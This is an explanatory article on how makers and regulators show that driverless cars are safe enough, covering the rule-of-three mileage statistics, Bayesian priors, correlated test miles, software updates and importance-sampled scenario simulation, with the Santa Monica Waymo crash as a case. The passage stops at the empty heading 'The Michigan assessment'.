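# Safety assurance for self-driving systems with finite data and limited computing

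## What must the makers of a self-driving system show, and what do their models leave out?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, from watching the road to steering and braking. Waymo runs taxis on such a system with nobody at the wheel. Engineers call this "Level 4" automation, which means that the car drives itself within stated limits and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong, because nobody on board stands ready to take over. Safety assurance is the work of showing that such a system is safe enough to put on the road and keep there.

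In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for self-driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. The regulation for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

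Both requirements concern future driving. A manufacturer must justify its claims about it using records of past driving, simulations of varying quality and computers of limited speed.

### One event, from sensor to brake

A driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps into its lane from behind a delivery van stopped at the kerb. In the classic design, a chain of separate modules handles the event.

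The system first senses its surroundings with cameras, which record images, and with radar and lidar, which measure distance by timing the echoes of radio waves and laser pulses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving*, put the data rate at 20 to 40 megabytes a second for one camera and 10 to 70 for one lidar. The van blocks both cameras and lidar, so the first trace of the pedestrian may be a few pixels and laser returns from a shoulder or a shoe.

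Perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, has to recognize a person from that trace. It outputs something like "pedestrian, this far ahead, at the corner of the van, moving left at walking pace". A single lidar scan can give the position, but estimating the speed usually takes several.

Prediction extends the description a few seconds into the future. The pedestrian may keep walking, stop on noticing the car, or turn back, and the software assigns a probability to each. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. It might brake hard, or brake and steer if the next lane is free. A cautious planner will also have slowed the car on the approach because the van hid part of the road. Finally, control converts the chosen path and speed into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects both as the car responds.

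In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, Simon Burton, a safety engineer at the car-parts supplier Bosch, traced how errors pass down this chain. Sensors are inaccurate for physical reasons, and the algorithms that interpret their data add further imprecision. The planner must then choose an action using this noisy, incomplete picture, and the result depends on conditions such as the road's grip. Other people also react to the car's movement, which changes the scene that the sensors record next.

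Some systems replace separate modules with a single neural network that learns to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, either by imitating human driving or by trial and error. Liu and colleagues thought this end-to-end design could reduce both the errors passed from module to module and the computation required. However, it makes safety assurance harder. When a modular car brakes late for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether perception missed the pedestrian or the planner waited too long. They can't do this with a network that merges the stages unless its designers also make it output a description of the scene.

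### What "safe enough" means

Makers design each self-driving system to drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. The ODD of the car in the example might cover the mapped streets of one city, up to 50 km/h, by day and night but not in snow. Vans at the kerb are part of that domain, so the maker has to account for them. If the maker can't find a convincing safety argument for some part of the domain, Burton advises shrinking the domain until there is one.

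Within the ODD, the standard engineering definition of safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, use an example similar to the one above. A collision with a pedestrian is a latent hazard wherever there is traffic. It becomes a hazardous event only when the car does something dangerous, such as failing to slow properly, with a pedestrian nearby. If nothing averts the collision, harm follows. The probability of harm depends on how often the dangerous behaviour arises, how much time the car spends where people are exposed to it, and how likely someone or something is to control the event. Risk combines that probability with the severity of the injury. A car that tends to brake late for pedestrians poses far more of this risk outside a school than on a motorway.

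Residual risk is the risk that remains once all safety measures are in place, and it never reaches zero. A pedestrian can always step out too close for the car to stop in time. The maker could have the car crawl past every van that might hide a pedestrian, but Nolte and colleagues point out that such extreme caution sacrifices the mobility people wanted from the car. Someone therefore has to decide how much residual risk is tolerable.

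The definitions differ on how much risk is acceptable. The international standard ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts", which leaves the judgement to society. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires that the overall risk to occupants and other road users be no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The UN's draft rules use a "competent and careful" human driver as the standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Human drivers include the drunk, the tired and the distracted, so a fleet could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

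Many people in the industry state the goal as a positive risk balance, meaning that the ADS should cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, an industry white paper reviewed in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), includes in this goal having fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. A system that prevented many rear-end collisions but struck more people emerging from behind vans might still reduce total harm. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) lists such shifts in risk among the reasons a credible target is hard to set, since the target should account for who bears the risk and use comparison rates from the same ODD instead of a national fatality rate.

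Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025) describe twelve criteria for approving a new release in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Some criteria concern rates over many miles, and others concern behaviour in single events. They write that nobody can yet combine the risks from all sources of harm into one number. Approval therefore depends heavily on judgement, which has to be written down in a form that others can challenge.

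Makers usually present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A much shortened part of the case for the pedestrian and the van might read as follows.

- Claim: within its ODD, the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles.
- Argument: the planner lowers the car's speed wherever a vehicle hides the road edge, and perception detects an emerging person early enough for the car to stop or to hit at a speed unlikely to cause serious injury.
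- Evidence: track tests with moving dummies, simulated encounters at many speeds and distances, and logs of real encounters from the test fleet.

A critic can ask whether the test dummies included children, whether the simulated vans block as much of the view as real ones, and whether the test fleet ever drove in a street this narrow. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the common worry that companies assemble safety cases after the fact to show only the favourable material, and they offer publishing their method as a partial remedy.

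### Parts that break, and parts that work but fall short

If the car hits the pedestrian, the cause may be a fault such as a loose camera cable or a crashed processor. Car makers have dealt with such faults for decades, and ISO 26262 covers those in electrical and electronic systems. Redundant parts and self-tests help, and engineers can often estimate failure rates by testing components.

A self-driving system can also fall short of what a situation requires even when every part works as built. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers these functional insufficiencies. The specification may omit something, such as the need to slow beside a van that hides the pavement. Or the technology may be unable to meet the specification. For example, a perception network may miss a child when only the head and one arm are visible. A spare copy of the same network would help little, since it would probably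 miss the child too.

Burton gives an example from 2017. Volvo had trained a system to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and predict their paths. When the company tested it in Australia, it could not handle the way kangaroos move, though no component had failed.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 more closely resembles the case of the pedestrian and the van. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV stopped in front. An empty Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB has not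 yet determined the cause.

Waymo's account describes no malfunction. According to *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before contact. The company adds that, by its own model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asks instead whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison seems to take the approach speed as given and measure only the reaction. A careful human might have been driving more slowly before the child appeared. If so, the shortfall would be in the system's specification, and a faster reaction would not fix it.

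Such shortfalls are also harder to fix than a loose cable. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports a new federal inquiry into whether the recall worked.

### Three idealisations

Methods for showing that a self-driving system is safe, from statistics to mathematical proof, start from a simplified model of the car and its surroundings. Three simplifications are common, and some methods combine them.

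One assumption is that developers know the situations the car will meet and that their data sample those situations fairly. A failure rate measured in tests applies on the road only if the test encounters have the same mix of streets, weather and people. For example, the recordings may come from wide streets in sunshine, while the car meets a person under an umbrella on a narrow street in the rain. Engineers call such a difference between the situations in the data and those on the road a distribution shift. Nolte and colleagues describe public traffic as a practically open world, in which developers cannot foresee every scenario. Waymo tries to gauge what it has not foreseen by tracking how often new types of high-injury scenario turn up. A 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues treats this as a matter for qualitative judgement.

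Another simplification is the assumption that there is enough data to train and test the system. The worst crashes are rare, so even an unbiased sample contains few of them, and showing a low death rate through test driving alone would take far more miles than a test fleet can cover before launch. For example, a fleet may record thousands of people standing beside vans but only a handful who step out a few metres ahead of the car at night in dark clothes.

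The last assumption is that computation is instant and unlimited. Many models of driving have the planner weigh every option and still respond to the world as it is now. In a real car, the computer needs time to process the pedestrian's first step, and both she and the car keep moving during that time. The computer can also examine only some of her possible paths before it has to send a command to the brakes. The delay between sensing something and acting on it, called latency, leaves the car less distance in which to brake.

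### Data for training, data for testing, and computing power

Public discussion tends to run together three separate shortages, as if "more data and faster chips" would cure them all.

Training data limit how good the system can become. With few recordings of people emerging from behind vans, the perception network may never learn to recognise a person when only a shoulder and a shoe are visible. The company also needs test data, which limit how much anyone can know about the system. The same recordings cannot fully serve both purposes, because a network may do well on scenes it was trained on and badly on new ones. A company with a thousand recordings of such encounters therefore has to set some aside for testing, which leaves fewer for training. Even if the resulting car is excellent, the company may not have enough test recordings to prove it.

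Computing power is limited both in the car and in the data centre, and adding more in one place does not remove the limit in the other. The car's computer must work fast enough to brake in time, within the vehicle's supply of electricity and cooling. Liu and colleagues gave a power budget of 500 watts for one leading processor of 2020 and more than 1,000 watts for the whole system with its sensors, and cited an estimate that the load could cut an electric car's range by up to 30 percent. In the data centre, calculations can take longer, but there are many more of them. Engineers want to replay the encounter with the van at every combination of speed, distance, light and walking pace, or to prove that no combination leads to a collision, but there are too many combinations for any data centre to work through.

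The shortages of data and computing interact, and easing one can worsen the other. A larger network may learn more from the same recordings and recognise the pedestrian when less of her body is visible, but it may also take longer to do so on the car's processor. Once engineers have installed it, the test results for the old network no longer describe the system in the car.

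## How many miles would prove that it is safe?

The most direct evidence that a self-driving car is safe is a long record of driving without killing anyone. The length required depends on how rarely human drivers kill people and how confident evaluators want to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose an ADS has fatal failures at a constant average rate of r per mile, and what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal failure is exp(−rn). If r is one in a million, the ADS has a 37 percent chance of completing a million miles without a fatal failure and a 5 percent chance of completing three million.

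The same formula can be used to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate from a fleet's record. If a fleet has driven n miles without a failure, the data rule out, at the 95% confidence level, any rate r that would have given such a record less than a 5 percent chance. The chance is exactly 5 percent when exp(−rn) = 0.05, which means rn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a given rate r, a fleet needs about 3/r failure-free miles.

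In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They used the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 (more exactly, 2.996) by that rate means the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

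The number of miles needed depends greatly on the type of harm and the level of confidence. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a system matches the human injury rate. For deaths, it would take 422 million miles at 99% confidence, or 64 million at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components.

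The benchmark also changes from year to year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. This raises the required distance from 252 million miles to 272 million, because a lower rate takes more miles to demonstrate. The agency's next release, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle* (2026), projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. That rate would require 303 million miles, though first quarters tend to have lower rates than the rest of the year.

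A test that allows no deaths also fails many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one that is ten times safer than humans still fails about a quarter of the time. The tester can instead plan a longer test, which must cover 435 million miles if it allows one death and 578 million if it allows two.

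The tester has to choose the number of miles in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) warns against extending a test after a failure, because the extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a company plans a test of 275 million miles but extends it to 435 million if there is one death. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

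### Larger distances for harder questions

Driving 275 million miles without a death would be enough to rule out that the car is as deadly as human drivers, but not to measure how safe it is. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20 percent at 95% confidence. The precision depends on the number of deaths counted, and this level requires about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive.

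The paper's third question is how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers if some deaths occur along the way. For a fleet whose true death rate is 20 percent lower, the paper's method gives about 5 billion miles. That figure is optimistic, because a fleet driving that distance passes only if it has no more than the expected number of deaths. A fleet that really was 20 percent safer would therefore pass only about half the time. Raising its chance to 80 percent takes about 11 billion miles by the same approximation.

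Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before launch that a self-driving car's rate of deaths and injuries is acceptable. A large commercial fleet can drive the miles needed after launch, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

In 1993, the computer scientists Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, had already argued that some software must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could show that it is. The standard example is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit would require a single copy to run for about 340,000 years without failing. Testing many copies at once would take fewer years but the same total hours of operation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) write in *Assessing Safety-Critical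 Systems from Operational Testing* that other evidence can make up for the missing testing only if it is good enough to justify very strong beliefs about the system before testing begins.

### Letting earlier evidence count

Before a self-driving car drives its first mile on a public road, its makers have tested components, analysed the design and run simulations. The rule of three leaves out this evidence, but Bayesian statistics can include it. The assessor uses the evidence to set a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the results of road driving.

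This changes the meaning of "95 percent confidence". In the rule of three, it means a car with an unacceptable rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing the clean record. In the Bayesian version, it means the assessor assigns a 95 percent probability to the rate being acceptable.

The difficulty is choosing a prior, because a record with few deaths or none has too little data to correct a bad choice. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different results. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, again gives a requirement of 275 million miles. The Jeffreys prior, another conventional choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and requires only about 176 million. A company could therefore reduce the requirement by about 100 million miles by switching priors, without any new evidence about its car.

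Zhao and colleagues address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that is least favourable to the car.

In the main example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car's death rate is at most 1.09 per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also accepts that the rate cannot be below one death per 10^15 miles, since tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. The assessor assumes nothing else about the rate. Many priors fit these two statements, and the task is to find the one that gives the lowest confidence after a clean record.

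A theorem in the paper identifies it. The 90 percent goes on a rate of exactly a hundredth of the human rate, the highest the assessor's belief allows. The other 10 percent goes just above the human rate. A car with that rate narrowly misses the target, so it is more likely to have a clean record than any more dangerous car.

The rest of the calculation compares two hypothetical cars, one good and one bad. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1 (90 percent) and have to reach 19 to 1 (95 percent). Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because the good car is more likely to produce it. After n such miles, the odds are multiplied by exp((p − ε)n), where p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. Setting this factor equal to 19/9 gives 69 million miles, the figure in the paper. Over that distance, the good car has a 99 percent chance of driving without a death,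 and the bad one has a 47 percent chance.

The evidence from the road is thus weak, and only about doubles the odds. Most of the final confidence was there at the start. The same formula shows how strongly the answer depends on the initial belief:

| Prior confidence that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence of beating the human rate |
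|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The belief also has to be about a rate well below the target. If the assessor is 90 percent sure only that the car is twice as safe as human drivers, the requirement doubles to 137 million miles, because the good car and the bad car are harder to tell apart. No matter how far the fleet drives, the method never supports a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because nothing in the prior justifies one.

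### What one death does

The theorem also covers records that include deaths, and there the result is far harsher. Suppose that one person dies during the test. An almost perfect car would hardly ever have produced that death. The least favourable prior therefore places its 90 percent on the lowest rate allowed, one in 10^15, where the death counts most heavily against it. With the other 10 percent still just above the human rate, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. (The same calculation for a stricter target reproduces the 3.88 billion miles that Zhao and colleagues give for one death.)

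Much of this jump comes from the lower limit on the rate, which nobody knows precisely. If the assessor could justify putting the whole 90 percent at a hundredth of the human rate, one death would raise the requirement to about 500 million miles. That is still more than the 435 million miles of an ordinary test planned to allow one death, so the strong prior, which saves 200 million miles if nobody dies, saves none after one death.

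Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one question is not always conservative for another. An assessor who wants the expected death rate, for example, has to find the worst case again, because reusing the prior from the calculation above would give too optimistic an answer.

### Where would 90 percent confidence come from?

Road testing cannot prove that a self-driving car is safe. By the rule of three, showing that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27 billion miles without a death.

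Zhao and colleagues place their hopes in simple safety subsystems that run alongside the main software, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If such a subsystem doesn't use machine learning, engineers can check it with established methods. They could then look at what fraction of similar subsystems, checked the same way, proved free of dangerous faults over long use. Simulated driving without failures could raise confidence further, to the extent that the simulator is trustworthy.

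When a car approaches a pedestrian partly hidden behind a van, a safe-stop function helps only if something triggers it in time. If the main perception software misses the pedestrian, the subsystem needs its own way to detect her, and recognising a person from a shoulder and a shoe is the kind of task for which engineers turned to machine learning in the first place. The confidence would have to cover the main software and the subsystem together, not just the part that is easy to check.

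In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, an earlier paper from the same group, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) say that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars is an unsolved problem. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning expert knowledge or experience with older systems into a prior. Until one exists, they recommend the flat prior, which means going back to 3/r. That seems to be the sensible default for a regulator. Conservative Bayesian inference prevents an assessor from adding unstated assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether the stated 90 percent was justified.

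### When miles are not separate trials

All of these calculations assume a constant failure rate, but the real rate varies with conditions. A wet street at night is more dangerous than an empty road at noon. The calculations still hold as long as the test miles contain the same mix of conditions as the miles to come. Suppose a car is ten times as likely to kill someone on a mile driven at night as on one driven during the day, and a tenth of its future driving will be at night. If only 2 percent of the test miles were at night, the fleet would need about 1.6 times as many fatality-free miles to support the same claim as it would with the right mix.

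The assumption that trips are independent is more troublesome. A thousand cars running the same software down the same street on sunny afternoons do not provide a thousand independent trials. If the software can handle that street, nearly every trip will go well, and we learn little from the extra trips about how it will handle other streets.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, built this doubt into conservative Bayesian inference. Their model has two unknowns: the chance of a failure on any given mile, and the chance that a failure on one mile is followed by another on the next. If the two are equal, the miles are independent, but if the second is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every mile has the same outcome as the first, so 100 million failure-free miles provide no more information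 than one.

If an assessor gives some weight to that extreme case, no number of clean miles can rule it out, because it predicts them perfectly. The earlier example, with 90 percent confidence in a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, required 69 million miles. If the assessor sees a 1 percent chance that the miles are positively correlated, Salako and Zhao's formula for a record without failures raises the requirement to about 82 million. At a 5 percent chance, no distance is enough, and confidence levels off just below 95 percent.

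Beyond a certain point, more clean miles reduce confidence. Even a very safe car has some chance of killing someone, so an extremely long clean record raises the suspicion that the routes may have been too easy or the recording system may have missed failures. With the 1 percent doubt, confidence falls back below 95 percent only after about 14 billion miles, so this decline has little practical importance for cars. The ceiling matters much more, because a doubt of a few percent about independence is reasonable.

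In another of their examples, an assessor who sees 100,000 tests without a failure and assumes the tests are independent can be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 5 in 100,000. With a doubt of just 0.35 percent about independence, the assessor can be 99 percent confident only that the rate is below 1 in 10.

A few failures can help here, because they show that the tests could produce failures and that somebody was recording them, which rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then keep growing toward certainty, but this takes many more miles, and more still if the failures came close together.

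### After an update

The calculations so far also assume that the car stays the same, but driverless cars get new software regularly, often because the old version did something wrong. Strictly, the count of miles should restart at zero with every release. At the other extreme, a company might add up all the miles it has ever driven, which assumes that a clean record from three versions ago applies in full to the current one.

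Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course. The assessor states a level of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again uses the least favourable case. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles of the earlier example. If the assessor is certain, all of those miles count towards the new version and it needs no further testing. At 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million new miles without a death, and at 80 percent it needs around 170 million.

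That last figure is larger than the 69 million miles needed for the old version from scratch, even though the assessor now has more information, because the starting belief about the new version is less direct. The assessor began with 90 percent confidence that the old version was a hundred times safer than human drivers. For the new version, the assessor has only the indirect claim that it is probably no worse than a car that was probably very safe. In the least favourable case, the old car was nearly perfect and the update made it slightly worse than a human driver. No number of clean miles by the old car counts against that possibility. If the engineers can make the same direct case for the new version as for the old, they can start from scratch and need 69 million miles again.

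The same mathematics applies when the car moves to a new city with the same software. The assessor then has to state how confident they are that the new streets are no more dangerous for the car than the old ones.

Engineers must use their judgement to decide how much confidence an update deserves. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can considerably alter a system's behaviour. Developers commonly check for such effects by replaying old sensor recordings through the new software, which avoids driving the miles again. If the sensors also change or move to a different place on the car, the old recordings no longer match what the new car would have recorded.

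A steady trend of improvement doesn't prove that a car is safe either. During tests with a human at the wheel, companies count disengagements, the occasions when the human takes over. In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted standard models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which contained 528 disengagements. After correcting the models for past forecasting errors, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. If the latest update has made the car more dangerous, the forecasts can't reflect the change until failures start to occur.

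Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. A nervous test driver may take over unnecessarily, and a relaxed one may miss a real hazard that happens to pass without harm. As the software improves, drivers may take over less often just because they are paying less attention. A company that wants a low count can also tell its drivers to intervene less.

### Getting more from each mile

Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts supplier Continental, looked for sound ways to reduce the required driving distance. They started from ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, which gives this distance as −ln(α)/A. A is the acceptable rate of harm, and α is the accepted chance of passing a bad system. Setting α to 5 percent gives the rule of three again, although the standard does not specify a confidence level. The group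 rated ten ways to reduce the distance and acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

One of the better-rated methods is to count dangerous behaviour instead of harm. For example, an automatic braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose another car is following closely in one case out of ten, its driver fails to react in time in one in five of those cases, and half of the resulting crashes are serious. Only one false braking in a hundred then causes serious harm, so the acceptable rate of false braking is a hundred times the acceptable rate of serious crashes, and the test can be a hundred times shorter. This reduction depends on the three fractions being right. They may be hard to estimate for a car that drives itself all the time, because the car's own behaviour affects how often other drivers follow closely and how well they can react.

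Another method splits the dangerous behaviour into a trigger and a response. For the pedestrian behind the van, one team could use the plentiful data from ordinary driving to measure how often people step out in front of the car, and another could separately test how often the car fails when they do. If each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the combined claim still has at least 95% confidence. The weak point is the use of data from an older car, since a new system may fail in different situations.

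Sequential testing evaluates the evidence continuously, so the tester can continue after a failure without invalidating the test. This reduces the driving needed when failures occur, but rarely when there are none. To shorten the minimum distance at 99% confidence, the tester would have to accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a car that is good enough.

Another approach estimates crash rates from near misses. Extreme value analysis, a method for estimating the chance of events more extreme than most of those on record, can use how close the car came to other road users to predict how often it will hit one. In studies of ordinary human driving, the predictions agreed with crash statistics and needed much less distance than waiting for collisions. But the results depend heavily on how the analyst measures closeness, so time to collision and distance in metres may give different crash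 rates for the same drives.

Betschinske and colleagues found no method that was both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none that could replace road testing altogether. They also considered redundant sensors, which reduce the amount of data needed only if the sensors do not fail together. Two other methods they rated would move much of the testing from public roads to replays of recorded drives and selected scenarios.

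## Can simulation and selected scenarios replace miles?

Most miles on a test drive are uneventful, so engineers learn little from them. Scenario-based testing focuses on the events that matter for safety. Engineers describe a kind of situation by a few parameters, estimate how often it occurs, run the car through many versions of it, mostly in simulation, and add up the risk.

### Adding up risk by scenario

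"A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle" is one scenario category. Its parameters might be the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, her walking pace and the lighting. Choosing a value for each parameter gives one concrete test case.

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, calculate risk by multiplying three quantities and adding up the products over every scenario in the ODD:

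risk per mile = Σ (encounters per mile) × (probability of a crash per encounter) × (harm per crash)

Suppose a car meets someone emerging from behind a parked vehicle once in 10,000 miles, hits the person in one of 2,000 such encounters, and causes a serious injury in one of ten collisions. This category adds one serious injury per 200 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without such an injury to show a rate that low through driving alone. With the formula, the fleet only has to drive enough to estimate how often the encounters occur. A million miles would yield about 100, enough to estimate their frequency to within 20 percent. The other two numbers come from tests and injury data.

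de Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) estimate the first quantity by counting scenarios in driving data. They assume that the data come from the same conditions as the ODD and that every scenario fits at least one category. Counts from one city may be badly wrong for another. Peng (2019), in *Mcity ABC Test*, cites a General Motors report in which the number of situations such as left turns and lanes blocked by construction differed by up to a factor of 40 per mile between San Francisco and Phoenix.

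The formula leaves out simulator errors and situations missing from the catalogue. It also treats the encounter rate as a property of the road, although it also depends on how the car drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot, making that driver more likely to cut in. The paper also points out that braking hard to avoid one crash can cause another if the car behind fails to stop.

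### Why plain simulation is slow

The obvious way to find the crash probability is to draw encounters at random, as they occur in traffic, and count the crashes. If the probability is p, then n runs produce about pn crashes, with a random scatter of about √(pn). The relative error is therefore 1/√(pn), and an error of 10 percent requires about 100 crashes. For a crash probability of one in a million per encounter, that means 100 million runs. (This takes "10 percent" as one standard error. Being within 10 percent at 95% confidence takes about 384 million.)

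If each run takes ten seconds of computing, 100 million runs would occupy one machine for 32 years. A data centre could complete those runs for one category, but a catalogue has many categories, and each software release needs new runs.

### Importance sampling

Nearly all of those runs are wasted on encounters that the car handles easily. Importance sampling draws the dangerous ones more often and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of encounter x on the road, and let c(x) be the chance that the car crashes in it. The tester picks a different distribution, q(x), for the simulation. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

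crash probability = Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

The right-hand side is an average over encounters drawn from q, with each crash weighted by p(x)/q(x). If the simulation makes an encounter a thousand times as common as it is on the road, each crash in that encounter counts as a thousandth of a crash. The identity holds only if q gives some probability to every encounter in which the car could crash.

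Take a car that crashes in only two kinds of encounter:

| Encounter | Share of encounters on the road | Chance of a crash | Contribution to the crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult steps out just ahead | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.5 in a million |
| Small child steps out just ahead | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.5 in a million |
| All others | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The true crash probability is one in a million. A tester who knows where the danger is simulates adults in half the runs and children in the other half. In 10,000 runs, the car hits about 250 adults, each with a weight of 2 in 100,000, and 2,500 children, each with a weight of 2 in a million. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives one in a million, with an error of about 3 percent. An estimate with a 10 percent error would need only 1,000 runs, compared with 100 million for plain simulation.

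Suppose the tester believes that adults are the problem and gives children only one run in 100,000. A campaign of 10,000 runs will probably include no child. About 95 percent of the time, it records no collision with a child, and the estimate comes out near 0.5 in a million, half the true value. The usual error formula gives a precision of about 4 percent, because the results contain no sign of the missing crashes. In the other 5 percent of campaigns, the car hits a child, that one crash carries a weight of 0.1, and the estimate jumps to about ten times the true value. The method is still "unbiased", meaning that its estimates average to the true value over many campaigns, but a tester usually runs only one campaign.

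Engineers can therefore produce more crashes without measuring risk. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes a generator that raised collision rates in simulated one-way traffic from 1.7–4.5 percent to 7.9–20 percent. Such a tool helps engineers find faults. To turn its crashes into a crash rate on real roads, they also need the weights, as the assurance company DNV explains in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

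In an early application to real driving software, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* used importance sampling to estimate that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, failed once every 1,250 miles of simulated motorway driving.

### From single encounters to whole traffic

A drive through a city involves dozens of other vehicles, each making a new choice every second. The weight of a simulated drive is the product of one ratio for each choice the tester altered. With hundreds of ratios, the weights vary so widely that a handful of drives determine the estimate, as the child did in the example.

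In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem. Most crashes involve few vehicles for a short time, and about 91.5 percent of US traffic deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes of one or two vehicles. The researchers therefore let nearly all the simulated traffic behave naturally, using probabilities from recorded driving, and altered one vehicle's behaviour at selected moments, so that only those few choices enter the weight. In a motorway simulation, this cut the necessary testing by several orders of magnitude.

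Two years later, Feng and colleagues published a method in *Nature* for training the background vehicles, called dense reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, and it works poorly when almost every moment of the training data is uneventful, so the researchers trained only on the dangerous moments. They then tested real cars among virtual vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the saving as a factor of one thousand in its headline, but as 99.99 percent of test miles, or a factor of ten thousand, in its text. Both figures measure how much the method speeds up testing. How well the results describe real roads depends on how closely the virtual traffic resembles real traffic.

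### The Michigan assessment

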